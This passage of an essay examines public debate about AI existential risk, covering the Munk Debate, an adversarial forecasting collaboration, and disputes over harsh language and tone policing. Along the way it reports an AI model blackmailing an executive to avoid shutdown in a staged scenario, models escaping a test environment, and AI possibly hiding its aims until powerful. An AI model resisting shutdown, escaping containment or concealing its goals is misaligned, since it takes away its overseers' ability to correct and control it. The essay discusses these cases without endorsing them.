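0.67x − 0.33x = 0.34x

If the same share of each side switched, that share would need to be only about 9% to produce a three-point loss. Nearly six points would move to LeCun and Mitchell and nearly three to Bengio and Tegmark, so LeCun and Mitchell would win without having persuaded a larger share of their opponents. Munk Debates (2023) was wrong to announce that only 3% of the audience had changed their opinions, because three points is the net change and many more people may have switched.

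Researchers have to match each person's answers from before and after an event to see how many people moved in each direction. Greg Kestin and Nate Soares did this at a Harvard event in March 2026, where Soares presented the argument of the book he wrote with Yudkowsky, and Kestin questioned him. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that 35 of 89 people changed their estimate of the risk, and 29 of those raised it.

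| How much they had heard about the topic before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers changed their views most and gained the most confidence. This may mean that the arguments are good and experienced people had already taken them into account, or that newcomers couldn't see what was wrong with them. The two self-described experts who lowered their estimates are too few to show which explanation is right. Kestin raised counterarguments, but nobody was on stage to defend the opposite view, and the speaker was one of the paper's two authors. The two events suggest that how an audience's views change depends heavily on who is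 on stage.

### How the speakers talked past each other

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who agreed with the motion, thought the speakers had often been answering different questions and listed five ways this happened.

One confusion was whether a disaster still counts as a threat if people's work prevents it. Fires seldom spread through modern cities, because cities have fire departments and building codes. Such fires could be called no threat, or a threat we have learned to manage. LeCun said there was no existential threat because engineers would solve the problem, while Bengio and Tegmark said people had to admit the threat in order to solve it. When a reader suggested that LeCun agreed with Bengio and Tegmark, Byrnes disagreed. He wrote that everyone on Earth could jump off a cliff at the same moment, but nobody needs a law or a research programme to prevent it. He thought LeCun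 saw extinction from AI in roughly this way, as something that ordinary human behaviour would prevent.

The speakers also drifted into arguing about when dangerous AI would arrive and whether language models would lead to it, though the motion mentioned neither. Byrnes observed that nobody would deny that a giant meteor due in 2123 was an existential threat. He criticised Bengio, who was on his own side, for nearly conceding that the worry made sense only if dangerous AI was less than 20 years away.

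All four speakers moved between the size of the danger and what governments should do about it. Byrnes's views show why these are separate questions. He put the chance of human extinction from AI within 30 years above 50%, yet weakly opposed the proposed ban on large training runs. He also complained that both teams chose arguments that conveyed a general feeling for or against AI.

Byrnes's last complaint was about Mitchell's claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms such as bias and misinformation. By that logic, he wrote, climate change distracts from obesity. A reader objected that public attention is limited and people have to set priorities. Byrnes agreed but thought the priorities depended on the disputed probability of extinction. A 10% chance of eight billion deaths means 800 million expected deaths, while a one-in-a-trillion chance means less than one hundredth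 of a death. The distraction argument is therefore persuasive only to people who already think the risk is tiny.

The motion made matters worse. *Munk Debate on AI*, a set of observations posted on LessWrong, quotes Tegmark as saying "We're just arguing that the risk is not zero percent" and LeCun as calling the risk "negligible". Both could be right if the risk were one in a million. The post suggests debating whether researchers should slow down or release their best models openly. It also notes that LeCun and Mitchell opposed the motion for different reasons. Mitchell thought superhuman AI too distant to take seriously, whereas LeCun expected gradual progress to that level and beyond, with engineers making AI safe along the way. We can't tell from a vote against the motion which of these views the voter found convincing.

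Even an attentive listener, an AI safety advocate who reviewed the debate on LessWrong, misheard Bengio as putting the chance of an existential catastrophe at 10 to 50%. Bengio wrote in to explain that the figure was for superhuman AI and came from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop.

### Argument, manner or presentation

Commentators who thought Bengio and Tegmark had done badly gave incompatible reasons. A comment under *Munk AI debate confusions and possible cruxes*, the forum copy of Byrnes's post, blamed the presentation, saying that the pair had decades of good research behind them but never described step by step how a catastrophe might happen. In MLST's *Munk Debate on AI commentary*, Tim Scarfe and David Foster blamed the argument, saying that Tegmark had given no credible mechanism by which AI could cause extinction. An audience would struggle to tell these faults apart,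 because a speaker who has a mechanism but explains it badly sounds much like one who has none.

The LessWrong reviewer thought the debaters' manner had affected the result. Mitchell rejected the fears so completely that LeCun, who admitted that advanced AI was possible and needed care, may have looked like the moderate. The reviewer also thought claims such as "people have always been afraid of technology" had an advantage because they required no background knowledge. The reviewer called all this highly speculative, and a single three-point swing isn't enough to confirm it.

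People disagreed about whether anyone had been rude. Mitchell called the fears "ungrounded speculation", which the reviewer considered aggressively dismissive. A sceptic replied that everyone had been polite, that "insufficiently grounded speculation" would have been more diplomatic, and that treating polite critics as aggressors could damage the movement's thinking. Both accepted that speakers may call a claim baseless if they give reasons, but they disagreed about whether Mitchell had given any. She had pointed out that researchers in the 1960s wrongly thought human-level AI was close. That is a weak reason for doubting a forecast made in 2023, but it is enough to make her remark criticism rather than dismissal.

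The same sceptic named Bengio the best of the four for staying calm and stressing his own uncertainty. For an outsider, such praise from an opponent is more useful evidence than the vote, because supporters can be expected to praise their own speaker. Another reader thought LeCun and Mitchell had the better points but still moved towards Bengio's position.

### Two months of organised disagreement

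The psychologist Daniel Kahneman was frustrated by scholars who talked past each other and cited only the evidence that suited them. *Bioethics and the value of disagreement* describes the alternative he pioneered, adversarial collaboration. The opponents agree on exactly where they differ and what evidence would settle the matter, then gather that evidence and publish it together, whoever turns out to be right.

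The Forecasting Research Institute adapted this method to AI after an earlier attempt at persuasion failed. In 2022 it ran a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters estimated threats to humanity and had incentives to share their best arguments. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views. The median AI specialist put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, compared with 0.38% for the median superforecaster. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly heard the case for AI risk.

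The follow-up ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023, and the institute published the results in 2024. The participants were 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people worried about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, were among those who recommended the worried participants. The sceptics read a series of essays making the case for concern and questioned specialists from organisations including DeepMind. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, and the two had to summarise each other's views. Moderators stepped in when discussions became combative. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

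In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues found that the groups remained far apart on the main question but agreed on others.

| Question | Median sceptic | Median worried participant |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance that AI kills more than 60% of humanity before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
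| Chance of AI that outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Chance that AI causes extinction, a halving of the population or very low well-being within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Date when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The sceptics expected powerful AI this century but thought the world would change slowly afterwards, that killing everyone would be very hard, and that long chains of theoretical argument were a poor guide to the future. The worried group started instead from a comparison with the many large animals that died out after humans arrived.

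Estimates changed only slightly, and mostly for reasons other than the discussions. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them cited the attention AI had begun to receive from governments and the public after the release of GPT-4.

The participants also looked for cruxes, meaning events by 2030 that would change their estimates. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find a system able to copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown. Yet learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Probability theory helps explain why. A person's estimate today must equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later:

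P(catastrophe) = P(event) × P(catastrophe | event) + P(no event) × P(catastrophe | no event)

In the institute's example, someone gives the discovery a 35% chance. They would put the risk at 28% if it happened and at 15.7% if testers found nothing. The weighted average is 20%, their current estimate. A sceptic whose estimate is 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance to an event that would raise it to 1%, because otherwise their current estimate would already be above 0.1%.

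This is some evidence against the idea, suggested by Field's survey, that critics would worry more if they knew the arguments. These sceptics had studied the arguments for weeks and could repeat them. But there were only 11 of them, most were forecasters rather than AI researchers, and the institute had chosen people who seemed collaborative. Other adversarial collaborations have had mixed results too. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had taken part in them whether anyone's beliefs had shifted. About 34% of the responses described a change, 24% described none, and 41% said it was complicated.

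The project couldn't identify which group knew more, but it recorded numerical forecasts from both groups that can help. Most of the questions will have answers by 2030, so the forecasts can be scored against them, which won't be possible for the Munk Debate.

### What opponents can sign together

Opponents can also write down what they agree on. In April 2025 two groups published widely read accounts of AI's future. *AI 2027* forecast that AI would transform the world within a decade, once it had automated AI research. *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, forecast gradual change, as with earlier inventions. That November, members of both groups published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025).

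Kapoor and colleagues agreed that AI would remain a fairly normal tool until somebody built a strong form of AGI, and that strong AGI, if it arrived soon, would not be normal at all. They expected systems to reach the top of most existing benchmarks by 2028, but warned that a high score doesn't mean a system can do the corresponding job. They thought AI might still fail at routine tasks in 2029 and be unsuitable where mistakes are intolerable. They also agreed that nobody had solved alignment, that companies should be more transparent, and that governments should watch for a laboratory secretly using AI to speed up its own research.

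Outsiders have good reason to take these points of agreement seriously, because Kokotajlo and Narayanan had publicly defended opposing forecasts and were unlikely to have copied each other. Their agreement is therefore closer to independent evidence, though opponents can still share a mistake. The agreement also corrects a false impression left by public quarrels, since someone who knew only the titles of the two works might think that Narayanan considered alignment solved or that Kokotajlo believed every benchmark result.

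The statement did not address the main dispute. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor explain that a middle position is hard to find because the two camps make different assumptions about cause and effect. They think AI's impact depends more on how quickly people and institutions adopt it than on what it can do in the lab. If AI could automate its own research, as *AI 2027* predicts, slow adoption elsewhere would matter much less.

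However, people may not need to agree on the odds to agree on what to do. One sceptic in the forecasting project thought that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25% chance. That is a surprising view for someone on the unworried side, and a debate with only two teams would probably have hidden it.

### The ideological Turing test

In Alan Turing's test, a machine passes if a judge who exchanges messages with it can't tell it from a person. The economist Bryan Caplan proposed an ideological version in 2011, after his fellow economist Paul Krugman claimed that liberals understood conservatives better than the reverse. In Caplan's version, a critic answers questions as a believer would, and judges compare the answers with those of real believers. The critic passes if the judges can do no better than guess.

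In AI, the test would require LeCun to write as someone who fears extinction and Yudkowsky to write as someone who thinks engineers will make AI safe. This is harder than summarising an opponent fairly, because the writer has to know which arguments believers find convincing and which they find embarrassing. Mitchell said in the debate that an intelligent machine would work out what people want. Saying so while posing as an advocate would probably give her away, because advocates generally accept that such a machine would know what people want and worry that it wouldn't care. Advocates could also fail when posing as their opponents. The reviewer was surprised by the result of the Munk Debate, and one LessWrong reader was just as surprised by the reviewer's summary, which the reader thought left out LeCun's and Mitchell's best points.

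The forecasting project came close to running such a test. At the end, participants listed the best arguments on each side, and the lists largely matched. Both groups wrote that extinction would require many things to go wrong and that theory had gone further than the evidence. A sceptic with the alias Blake imitated the other side's irritation, writing "Their smug dismissiveness notwithstanding" before complaining that sceptics had no answer to instrumental convergence. One difference might have identified the sceptics, who were much more likely to list simple caution in the face of an extreme danger among the best arguments for concern. But the test was weaker because the researchers compared the lists themselves instead of asking blind judges to tell them apart.

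An outsider would learn more from a failure than from a pass. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of experts and 40% of non-experts would pass. An outsider who started at even odds should then be 67% confident that a person who passes is an expert, and 25% confident that a person who fails is one. Passing also shows only that the critic understands the position, just as a historian of astrology could pass as an astrologer. Because a chatbot can now write a convincing imitation of either camp, the test would have to take place live.

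### Which version of an argument a critic must answer

Both camps complain that opponents attack a straw man, a weak version of an argument that its defenders don't hold. Some ask critics to build a steel man instead, the strongest version they can think of. "Unfalsifiable stories of doom" shows why this is difficult. Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI meant to automate work, published the essay in November 2025 to answer people who said its work would destroy the world. The company found no single text that all AI safety advocates accepted, so it chose Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The essay argues that the book relies on analogies, especially with evolution, and that no good behaviour by present AI systems could ever count against it.

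It was fair to treat the book as Yudkowsky and Soares's case, because they wrote it to persuade the public. Legislators may also read it, so it is worth answering even if someone else has a better argument. But refuting it would do little to weaken the case of the worried participants in the forecasting project, whose median estimate was 20% and who had reasons that don't depend on near-certainty. A critic can attack any version of the argument, as long as they draw conclusions only about that version.

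The opposite abuse is to escape every refutation by pointing to another version of the argument. Yudkowsky called this "logical rudeness" when one person did it. A movement can do it without anyone being dishonest. One advocate may defend the book while another says the real case is in a technical report, and neither has to concede when the other loses a debate.

The charge of unfalsifiability is partly right. If a dangerous AI would hide its aims until it was powerful, good behaviour today is weak evidence of safety, but it is still some evidence if bad behaviour is evidence of danger. Suppose systems would appear well behaved 90% of the time if we were heading for disaster and 99% of the time if we weren't. Someone who initially thinks disaster is 50% likely should lower that to about 48% after seeing good behaviour, or raise it to about 91% after seeing bad behaviour. If good behaviour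 were equally likely in both cases, bad behaviour would be too, and neither would be evidence. An advocate who cites every rogue agent as a warning therefore has to accept that well-behaved systems are slightly reassuring. A critic who attributes every incident to bad engineering, as LeCun does, can't treat a year without incidents as proof of safety.

Rosenberg and colleagues report that the participants worried about AI risk would become less worried if METR and similar testers found no dangerous abilities by 2030. People can check what the testers find before any catastrophe, so at least these participants' version of the argument is falsifiable.

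Mitchell's standard has the opposite problem. Byrnes thought she was asking for a mathematical model, already tested against data, before she would take the risk of extinction seriously. He imagined astronomers watching a fleet of alien ships approach the Earth. Nobody would have a tested model of what the aliens might do, but it would be foolish to call the danger negligible. The example shows that a risk can deserve attention without such a model, but not that AI resembles the fleet, since the astronomers can see the ships and nobody has yet seen a superintelligence.

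Neither side can be trusted to choose alone which version of the argument to debate, because critics will be tempted to pick the weakest and defenders can keep changing their choice. Before the debate, the defender could name a text and say which of its claims, if false, would change their mind. The critic would then have to state those claims in words the defender accepts before attacking them. This would take longer than a six-minute opening statement, but the audience would know what each side had agreed to defend.

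## Arguments for and against harsh language

Opponents can agree on which version of an argument to debate and still disagree about how harshly they may attack it. Harsh language includes ridicule, contempt and attacks on motive, but also blunt warnings and severe criticism, which need not insult anyone. People on both sides of the AI dispute defend harsh language on principle, but several of their arguments justify only bluntness.

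### When softer wording drops the criticism

Suppose a laboratory publishes a reassuring estimate of the risk from its next model. A critic who thinks the estimate is too low can easily say so politely. But the critic may also believe that the laboratory ignores any evidence that would delay a product, so nobody should trust its next estimate either. People who make such charges on LessWrong complain that readers treat them as attacks and suggest gentler wording, such as "I would weigh the evidence differently". A critic who adopts that wording disputes a single estimate and drops the charge about how the laboratory produces all of them.

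Defenders of harsh language argue that some of the most useful criticisms concern how a person or organisation reaches conclusions. Such criticisms always lower someone's standing, so a community that forbids that will never hear them. Both points are sound, but they don't show that critics need harsh words. "The laboratory left four unfavourable tests out of its last three reports" contains no insult, but it would greatly damage the laboratory's standing if it were true.

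Defenders of harshness reply that the laboratory would take offence at that sentence too, so careful wording gains nothing. But careful wording does help, because the audience can check whether the four tests exist. Words like "fraud" also suggest that the speaker wants someone punished, which gives the accused a reason to hide more. The argument therefore justifies accusing people of bad reasoning, or even bad motives, when the critic has evidence, but it doesn't justify contempt.

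### Whether readers should get over their discomfort

Another defence of harsh language is that people who ignore a true criticism because of its tone are harming themselves, and should learn not to. Philip Greenspun, a founder of the software company ArsDigita, wrote that its executives stopped listening to him because his criticism had hurt their feelings. He contrasted their reaction with his own experience in his first week as a graduate student, when a professor at MIT told him that he was stuck on a problem because he knew nothing and wasn't working hard. The remark was unkind, but Greenspun learned from it what he had to do.

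The case for harsh language is weak where it assumes that readers can learn from harsh critics without much time or distress. One LessWrong participant said that tense arguments had ruined weeks of sleep, and suspected that organisations under constant criticism had learned to ignore it. Readers also don't have time for every critic, so they have to choose among them. A defender of harsh language can answer that readers may skip any critic they like, as long as they don't conclude that the critic is wrong.

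That answer seems right, but it is advice for readers and doesn't justify writers insulting them, just as drivers' duty to watch for careless pedestrians doesn't excuse pedestrians from looking before they step into the road.

### Courage without insult

Nate Soares (2025) makes the best-known case for blunt warnings in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. He urges people, especially those who work in AI policy, to say what they believe about the danger "loudly and often". He argues that listeners pick up social cues, so a speaker who seems ashamed of a belief encourages them to treat it as shameful. He adds that Nobel laureates and the heads of AI labs share the concern, so nobody needs to present it as a fringe idea.

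Soares also thinks people notice when a proposal doesn't match the fear behind it. His example is SB 1047, a California bill that would have more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction. After the legislature passed the bill and the governor vetoed it, a friend who had helped write it concluded that it had been slightly too controversial, while Soares concluded that it had been too timid. He pointed to politicians such as Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance, who talked about AI regulation as a handicap in the race with China or a gift to established companies, not as protection against extinction. He thought asking for annual reports looked "fishy" if the bill's supporters really expected everyone to die. He admits that he and his friend each read the same events as support for what they already believed, so the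 events don't show which of them was right.

His other evidence comes from seeking endorsements for the blunt book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Of about seven national security professionals they approached, five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. But most elected officials and most people working in AI declined to comment, and no member of Congress who praised the book privately would do so in public. The endorsements show that a blunt book can impress some serious people, but not that it did better than a cautious one would have, because there was no cautious version to compare.

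Soares says that courage is "not about being impolite". A speaker can tell a senator what they believe, add that the senator doesn't have to agree, and offer to work together on other things in the meantime. In the comments, he approves of speakers who say that the risk isn't tiny and that, as they see it, AI is the listener's most likely cause of death. He disapproves of people who worry mainly about superintelligence but say only that it would be bad if AI helped terrorists to make bioweapons, which is polite but hides their main concern.

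The best objection to Soares concerns his advice to treat the danger as obvious. A commenter whose own manner had received mixed reviews warned that listeners who don't find it obvious will wonder whether the speaker thinks they are idiots, and will feel less free to ask why. Soares replied that he didn't want anyone to fake certainty. He wanted advocates to stop sounding hesitant merely because other advocates put the risk at 25% instead of 90%. But he overstated the agreement in the same discussion, writing that hardly anyone who has studied the issues thinks the chance of danger is "really small". Other commenters corrected him, and the sceptics in the 2023 forecasting project are further counterexamples.

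Some advocates think courage requires more than Soares asks. One LessWrong commenter argued that if you can't call the people building a deadly technology the enemy, nobody will believe you are as worried as you say. Evan Hubinger's response to a colleague's resignation suggests otherwise. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, he warned that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Fortune (2026) reports that Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, publicly agreed, writing that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and putting the chance above 10% within a decade. His statement insulted nobody, and few readers could have doubted that he meant it.

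Coxon's warning went viral. Fortune (2026) counts it as at least the fifth notable resignation or mass statement over safety from the leading laboratories since 2023, and finds that the earlier ones drew less attention. Bluntness can't explain all of the attention, because Coxon was an insider, colleagues who still worked at Anthropic confirmed some of what he said, and OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment two months earlier. But the case shows that a speaker can attract attention without calling anyone an enemy.

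### Ridicule as praxis

Critics of AI risk also defend harsh language. Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, director of research at Gebru's institute, host a podcast on which they mock exaggerated claims about AI. They call their method "ridicule as praxis" (praxis means putting theory into practice). In *The AI Con*, Bender and Hanna (2025) describe their jokes as needles for popping hype, strengthened by linguistic and sociological analysis and sharpened by humour.

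Bender and Hanna argue that AI companies and people who warn of extinction both receive unearned respect, partly because of how they present their claims. Writing "probability of doom" as p(doom), for example, makes it look like a serious measurement, though Bender and Hanna think such estimates rest on fantasy rather than data. A solemn rebuttal would treat the number as a proper subject for debate, whereas laughter invites people to ask where it came from. In This Is Hell!'s *Recognizing AI Hype and How People Can Fight Back*, they compare such ridicule to pointing out that the emperor has no clothes. They also want to redirect attention to people already harmed by automated systems, such as Porcha Woodruff. Facial recognition software matched her to a thief, so Detroit police arrested her when she was eight months pregnant.

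The comparison with the emperor contains the weakest premise. Anyone in the crowd could see that he was naked, but most people can't tell whether Hinton and Bengio are wrong about AI, so they have to trust whoever is laughing. Bender and Hanna can reply that they supply analysis along with the joke, and their book has endnotes that readers can check. A hostile review, *"The AI Con" Con*, concedes that the book is funny but says Bender and Hanna rarely answer objections.

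In *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* (Bender and Hanna, 2026), the hosts and their guest, the technology policy researcher Nathalie Maréchal, watched clips of a panel on existential risk organised by Senator Bernie Sanders. Tegmark told the panel about an AI that had blackmailed a chief executive to avoid being shut down. He called it an experiment but didn't explain that the scenario was invented. Bender did, describing it as interactive fiction that Anthropic had written with its model Claude. The correction was useful, but it leaves open whether a model might act the same way in a real company.

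Their mockery was less useful when the AI researcher David Krueger said that the leading companies were using AI to write almost all their code. Hanna replied, "That's bullshit," and asked for his evidence. The question was fair, but AI does now write most of the code at those companies, so listeners who laughed along came away less well informed than if they had believed Krueger.

Bender and Hanna also ridicule people who have no authority to lose. Mulvihill (2026), in *CBR*, quotes their advice to make fun of friends' AI-generated art on Instagram and "troll the hell out of them". Mulvihill approves of the advice as a reminder that resistance can be part of everyday social life. But ridiculing a friend doesn't undermine anyone's authority, so the advice needs some other justification, such as making the use of AI embarrassing. The Hungarian experiment on conspiracy beliefs suggests that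 ridicule can work, but it would work just as well against a harmless habit as against a harmful one.

### Insult as a symmetric weapon

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2017), in *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons*, calls a technique a symmetric weapon if it works equally well for people who are right and people who are wrong. His examples are violence, emotional rhetoric and engaging documentaries. He considers reasoned debate an asymmetric weapon because, under good conditions, people who are right can produce better evidence. A side that relies on symmetric weapons, he writes, can at best "win by coincidence". Alexander doesn't discuss insults, but his argument extends to them easily, since people can insult their opponents whether or not they are right.

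A small advantage can add up. Suppose people who are right win 50% of exchanges of insults and 52% of exchanges of arguments, and that each exchange is independent.

| Number of exchanges | Chance that the right side has won more than half, by insult | The same, by argument |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 46% | 62% |
| 1,000 | 49% | 89% |

The calculation depends on the extra 2%, which exists only if the audience can recognise better evidence at least slightly more often than chance. Alexander knows that this is hard, and he wants both people to take part voluntarily, talk directly to each other, avoid personal attacks, stick to one subject and have no crowd cheering them on. The Munk Debate had a crowd of thousands and four speakers who drifted between subjects, and quarrels on Twitter usually meet none of these conditions. So argument may have little advantage where people most often argue about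 AI.

Reasoned argument is also slow. After Alexander wrote an essay against Donald Trump, some of Trump's supporters told him it had partly persuaded them, though they still disagreed with him. He finds this encouraging, but an advocate who expects superintelligence within five years may think there is no time to persuade people gradually. Alexander accepts that people should use symmetric weapons when the other side will use theirs, but he denies that this can be a long-term solution.

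Alexander doesn't require opponents to admire each other. Researchers on both sides of the dispute over the backfire effect worked together on a larger study, which found that corrections generally didn't backfire. He says the project would have succeeded even if one team had been secretly laughing at the other, provided that both assumed good faith, which implies that they could feel contempt but had to keep it private.

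### Critch on promoting enmity

In *Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety* (Critch, 2026), Critch returns to the subject of tone and argues that some activists raise the risk of catastrophe by encouraging powerful groups to see each other as enemies. He distinguishes enmity from conflict, since people in conflict may still look for a solution that suits everyone, while enemies generally don't. He illustrates the idea with an example in which Alice knows two rival groups, X and Y.

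| How strongly Alice promotes enmity | What she does |
|---|---|
| Not at all | When an outsider asks privately whether the two leaders hate each other, she says she isn't sure |
| Minimally | She once tells a colleague with no link to either group that the leaders basically hate each other |
| Weakly | She tells a few colleagues who have links to both groups |
| Moderately | At a meeting involving both groups, she says that they obviously want to destroy each other if they can |
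| Strongly | In a prominent post, she tells X's leader that Y's leader hates him and wants to destroy him |

Alice insults nobody in any of these cases, and she may be telling the truth in all of them. The cases differ mostly in who hears her and how emphatically she speaks. Besides good manners, Critch is therefore asking people who sincerely believe that two groups are enemies to consider how often, and where, they say so.

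A simple model shows why this might matter. Let q be the chance that the other side would honour an agreement, G the gain if it does and L the loss if it doesn't. Negotiating is worthwhile when

q × G > (1 − q) × L

If G is 10 and L is 20, a leader should negotiate only if q is above two thirds. A widely read post predicting enmity could lower a leader's estimate of q from 70% to 60%, which would be enough to make them decide against talks. Once one side starts preparing for a fight, the other has a good reason to do the same, so the post would then have helped cause the enmity it predicted.

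Critch's public example is a post in which Yudkowsky told Pete Hegseth that the leaders of AI companies would "discard you like used toilet paper" if they could. Critch doesn't think they would. He was also struck that none of the top-ranked replies asked whether it was wise to encourage enmity between military leaders and AI developers. But relations were already bad. Fortune (2026) reported in late February that Pentagon officials were publicly questioning Amodei's character during a dispute over military uses of Anthropic's AI. Critch grades a statement by how emphatic it is compared with what else the speaker could have said, even if everyone already believes it. His scale therefore doesn't measure how much harm the post did.

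One commenter objected that one side may already be hostile while the other is not. If the AI companies are planning to take power from governments without the governments knowing, a warning protects the governments. In the model, if the true value of q were 30%, negotiating would lose 11 points on average, and an alarming post would prevent that loss. Someone else went further and argued that returning hostility gives an aggressor a reason to negotiate. Critch agreed that warning people about real enemies can help them, but he didn't think Yudkowsky was doing this, because Yudkowsky had also attacked Hegseth's position as even worse than Amodei's. The commenter read the post as a warning to political leaders in general, which would make it less odd.

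Another reader thought Critch's advice would distort the search for truth, and gave Altman and Amodei as an example. This reader thought their relationship had gone beyond ordinary competition. Policymakers hold summits and draft plans on the assumption that the two can cooperate, so they need to know if that is false. People who soften the facts to keep the peace may also lose the trust of readers who value honesty above all.

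This is a serious drawback, and Critch acknowledges that the benefits of open discussion may sometimes outweigh the harm. His advice is easiest to follow when a statement is a guess about what someone secretly wants. Anyone can report what Altman and Amodei have said about each other. Yudkowsky's post made a claim about what several people would do with powers they don't yet have, and Hegseth cannot check it from the short phrase Critch quotes.

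### Tone policing and a test for it

Critch expects people who follow his advice to be accused of tone policing, which means objecting to how someone says something in a way that avoids or punishes what they say. He defines the term more narrowly. He argues that policing involves a threat, so a person who objects gently and threatens nobody is only "tone moderating". His definition excludes all polite objections, even though a polite objection can change the subject just as well as a rude one. None of the replies Critch recommends, such as telling someone that their words seem escalatory, addresses whether the words are true.

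A better test is to ask the objector to restate the criticism in acceptable words without losing any of its content. The critic should then say whether anything is missing, and state the missing part as a claim that could be true or false. If nothing is missing, the objector can fairly ask for the new wording but still has to answer the criticism. An objector who insists on a version that omits a supported claim is tone policing. The table applies this test to four real sentences, including two from the podcast about Sanders's panel and one from the replies to Critch.

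| Original | Acceptable version | What the new version loses |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky to Hegseth: AI leaders would "discard you like used toilet paper" | "They would remove you from power if they could" | The humiliating image |
| Maréchal on Tegmark: "this man doesn't even know what an experiment is" | "Looking at animals in a zoo does not test whether intelligence gives control" | The claim that a physicist doesn't know what an experiment is |
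| Bender: "Tegmark doesn't seem to know how to use a microphone" | None that bears on AI | Nothing that bears on AI |
| A commenter on Critch's post: "a false equivalence between AI risk and random crackpot beliefs, which is dishonest" | "The comparison fails, because no accomplished scientist says that vaccines could kill everyone" | The accusation of dishonesty |

Yudkowsky could make the same claim without the toilet paper, so someone who disliked only that wording could ask him to drop it. No rewording could satisfy Critch, because he objected to telling Hegseth so prominently that the AI companies are his enemies, and a polite version would still do that. The people who worried about truth-seeking had understood Critch correctly. An objection like his needs an argument that the claim is false or that saying it does more harm than good.

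Maréchal was responding to Tegmark's story about an "experiment" in which he took his three-year-old son to the zoo and found that the cleverest species was not in the cages. The polite version keeps her point and drops something she probably didn't mean literally. Hanna and Bender then made better criticisms, which a listener who stopped paying attention at the microphone joke would have missed. Hanna doubted that one species dominates another because it is more intelligent, and Bender noted that viruses and bacteria can kill us.

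The last sentence in the table is the hardest case because the polite version does lose a claim. The commenter was answering someone who had compared people who fear AI with people who fear vaccines and genetically modified food. If the comparison was deliberately misleading, readers deserved to know. But the commenter gave no reason to think so, and the other person may have just found the cases similar. An objector could therefore ask the commenter to support the accusation or withdraw it, as we would with any other claim.

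Anyone can apply the test without guessing why the objector is complaining, which is useful because requests for calm often come from people who would benefit from it. In Fortune, Angelo (2026) reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, asked industry leaders to tone down their rhetoric while some of them were facing personal attacks. Their safety was a good reason to ask, but OpenAI also has a commercial interest in less alarm. A company leader who thinks AI might kill everyone could comply by giving the same warning in less dramatic language, but dropping the warning would remove the criticism too.

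### Whom the speaker wants to win over

Whether harsh words work also depends on whom they are meant to persuade. One reader of Critch's post feared that calling AI developers evil would drive away researchers who might otherwise change their minds. A commenter who considered the developers enemies answered that researchers weren't the intended audience. The commenter argued that many people want highly paid jobs at AI laboratories, so persuading one researcher to leave delays AI only by the difference in ability between that person and the replacement. On this view, advocates should aim to build a movement strong enough to stop the work by law, and anger may help them build it.

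This calculation leaves out the warning that came with Coxon's resignation. Anthropic could replace him as a researcher, but a replacement would not have issued that warning, and colleagues who stayed at the company made it more credible. A movement that wants to convince the public needs such witnesses, and it will find fewer of them if it treats everyone at the laboratories as a murderer. The commenter once asked on LessWrong whether "murderer" was fair and says the replies showed it wasn't appropriate, so objections from one's own side evidently can change how a person talks.

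Bender and Hanna have a partly different aim. Bender has said that the ridicule on their podcast, *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*, is supposed to be cathartic. She told KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine* that some listeners feel isolated among colleagues who love the technology, and that it is a joy to hear from people who say they are "so glad I'm not the only one". Ridicule probably serves this purpose well without having to convert anybody. In Hendrix (2025), *Taking on the AI Con*, Hanna said that educating policymakers had been "really awful" but educating the public had been fruitful, citing as evidence readers who were grateful to see their own feelings put into arguments. Those readers already agreed with her, so their gratitude doesn't show that the jokes persuade anyone else.

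A public joke also reaches people the speaker wants to persuade. In their episode about Sanders, Bender and Hanna regretted that a politician they admired had started to believe in extinction from AI, and Maréchal asked, "Bro, where's your brain?" Bender later asked how to show policymakers how many of the advocates' predictions had failed, and whether doing so would help. Maréchal thought it would probably persuade their staff, who could then try to persuade the politicians.

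## Who is to blame when a debate turns hostile

In *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety*, Critch wrote that many of LeCun's opponents were "to blame" for the poor quality of the debate around him, and at least one reader took this as an excuse for LeCun. Being to blame can mean having caused a bad outcome, having done wrong in causing it, or having a duty to put it right, and these descriptions often fit different people.

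### Cause, fault and repair

An advocate who politely corrects a critic may cause an angry reply without doing anything wrong. It is also possible to do wrong without making the critic any angrier, as when an advocate sends an abusive message that the critic never opens. The person best placed to improve a quarrel may have had no part in starting it. In the 2019 Facebook debate, for example, Bengio summarised what each side had left unanswered.

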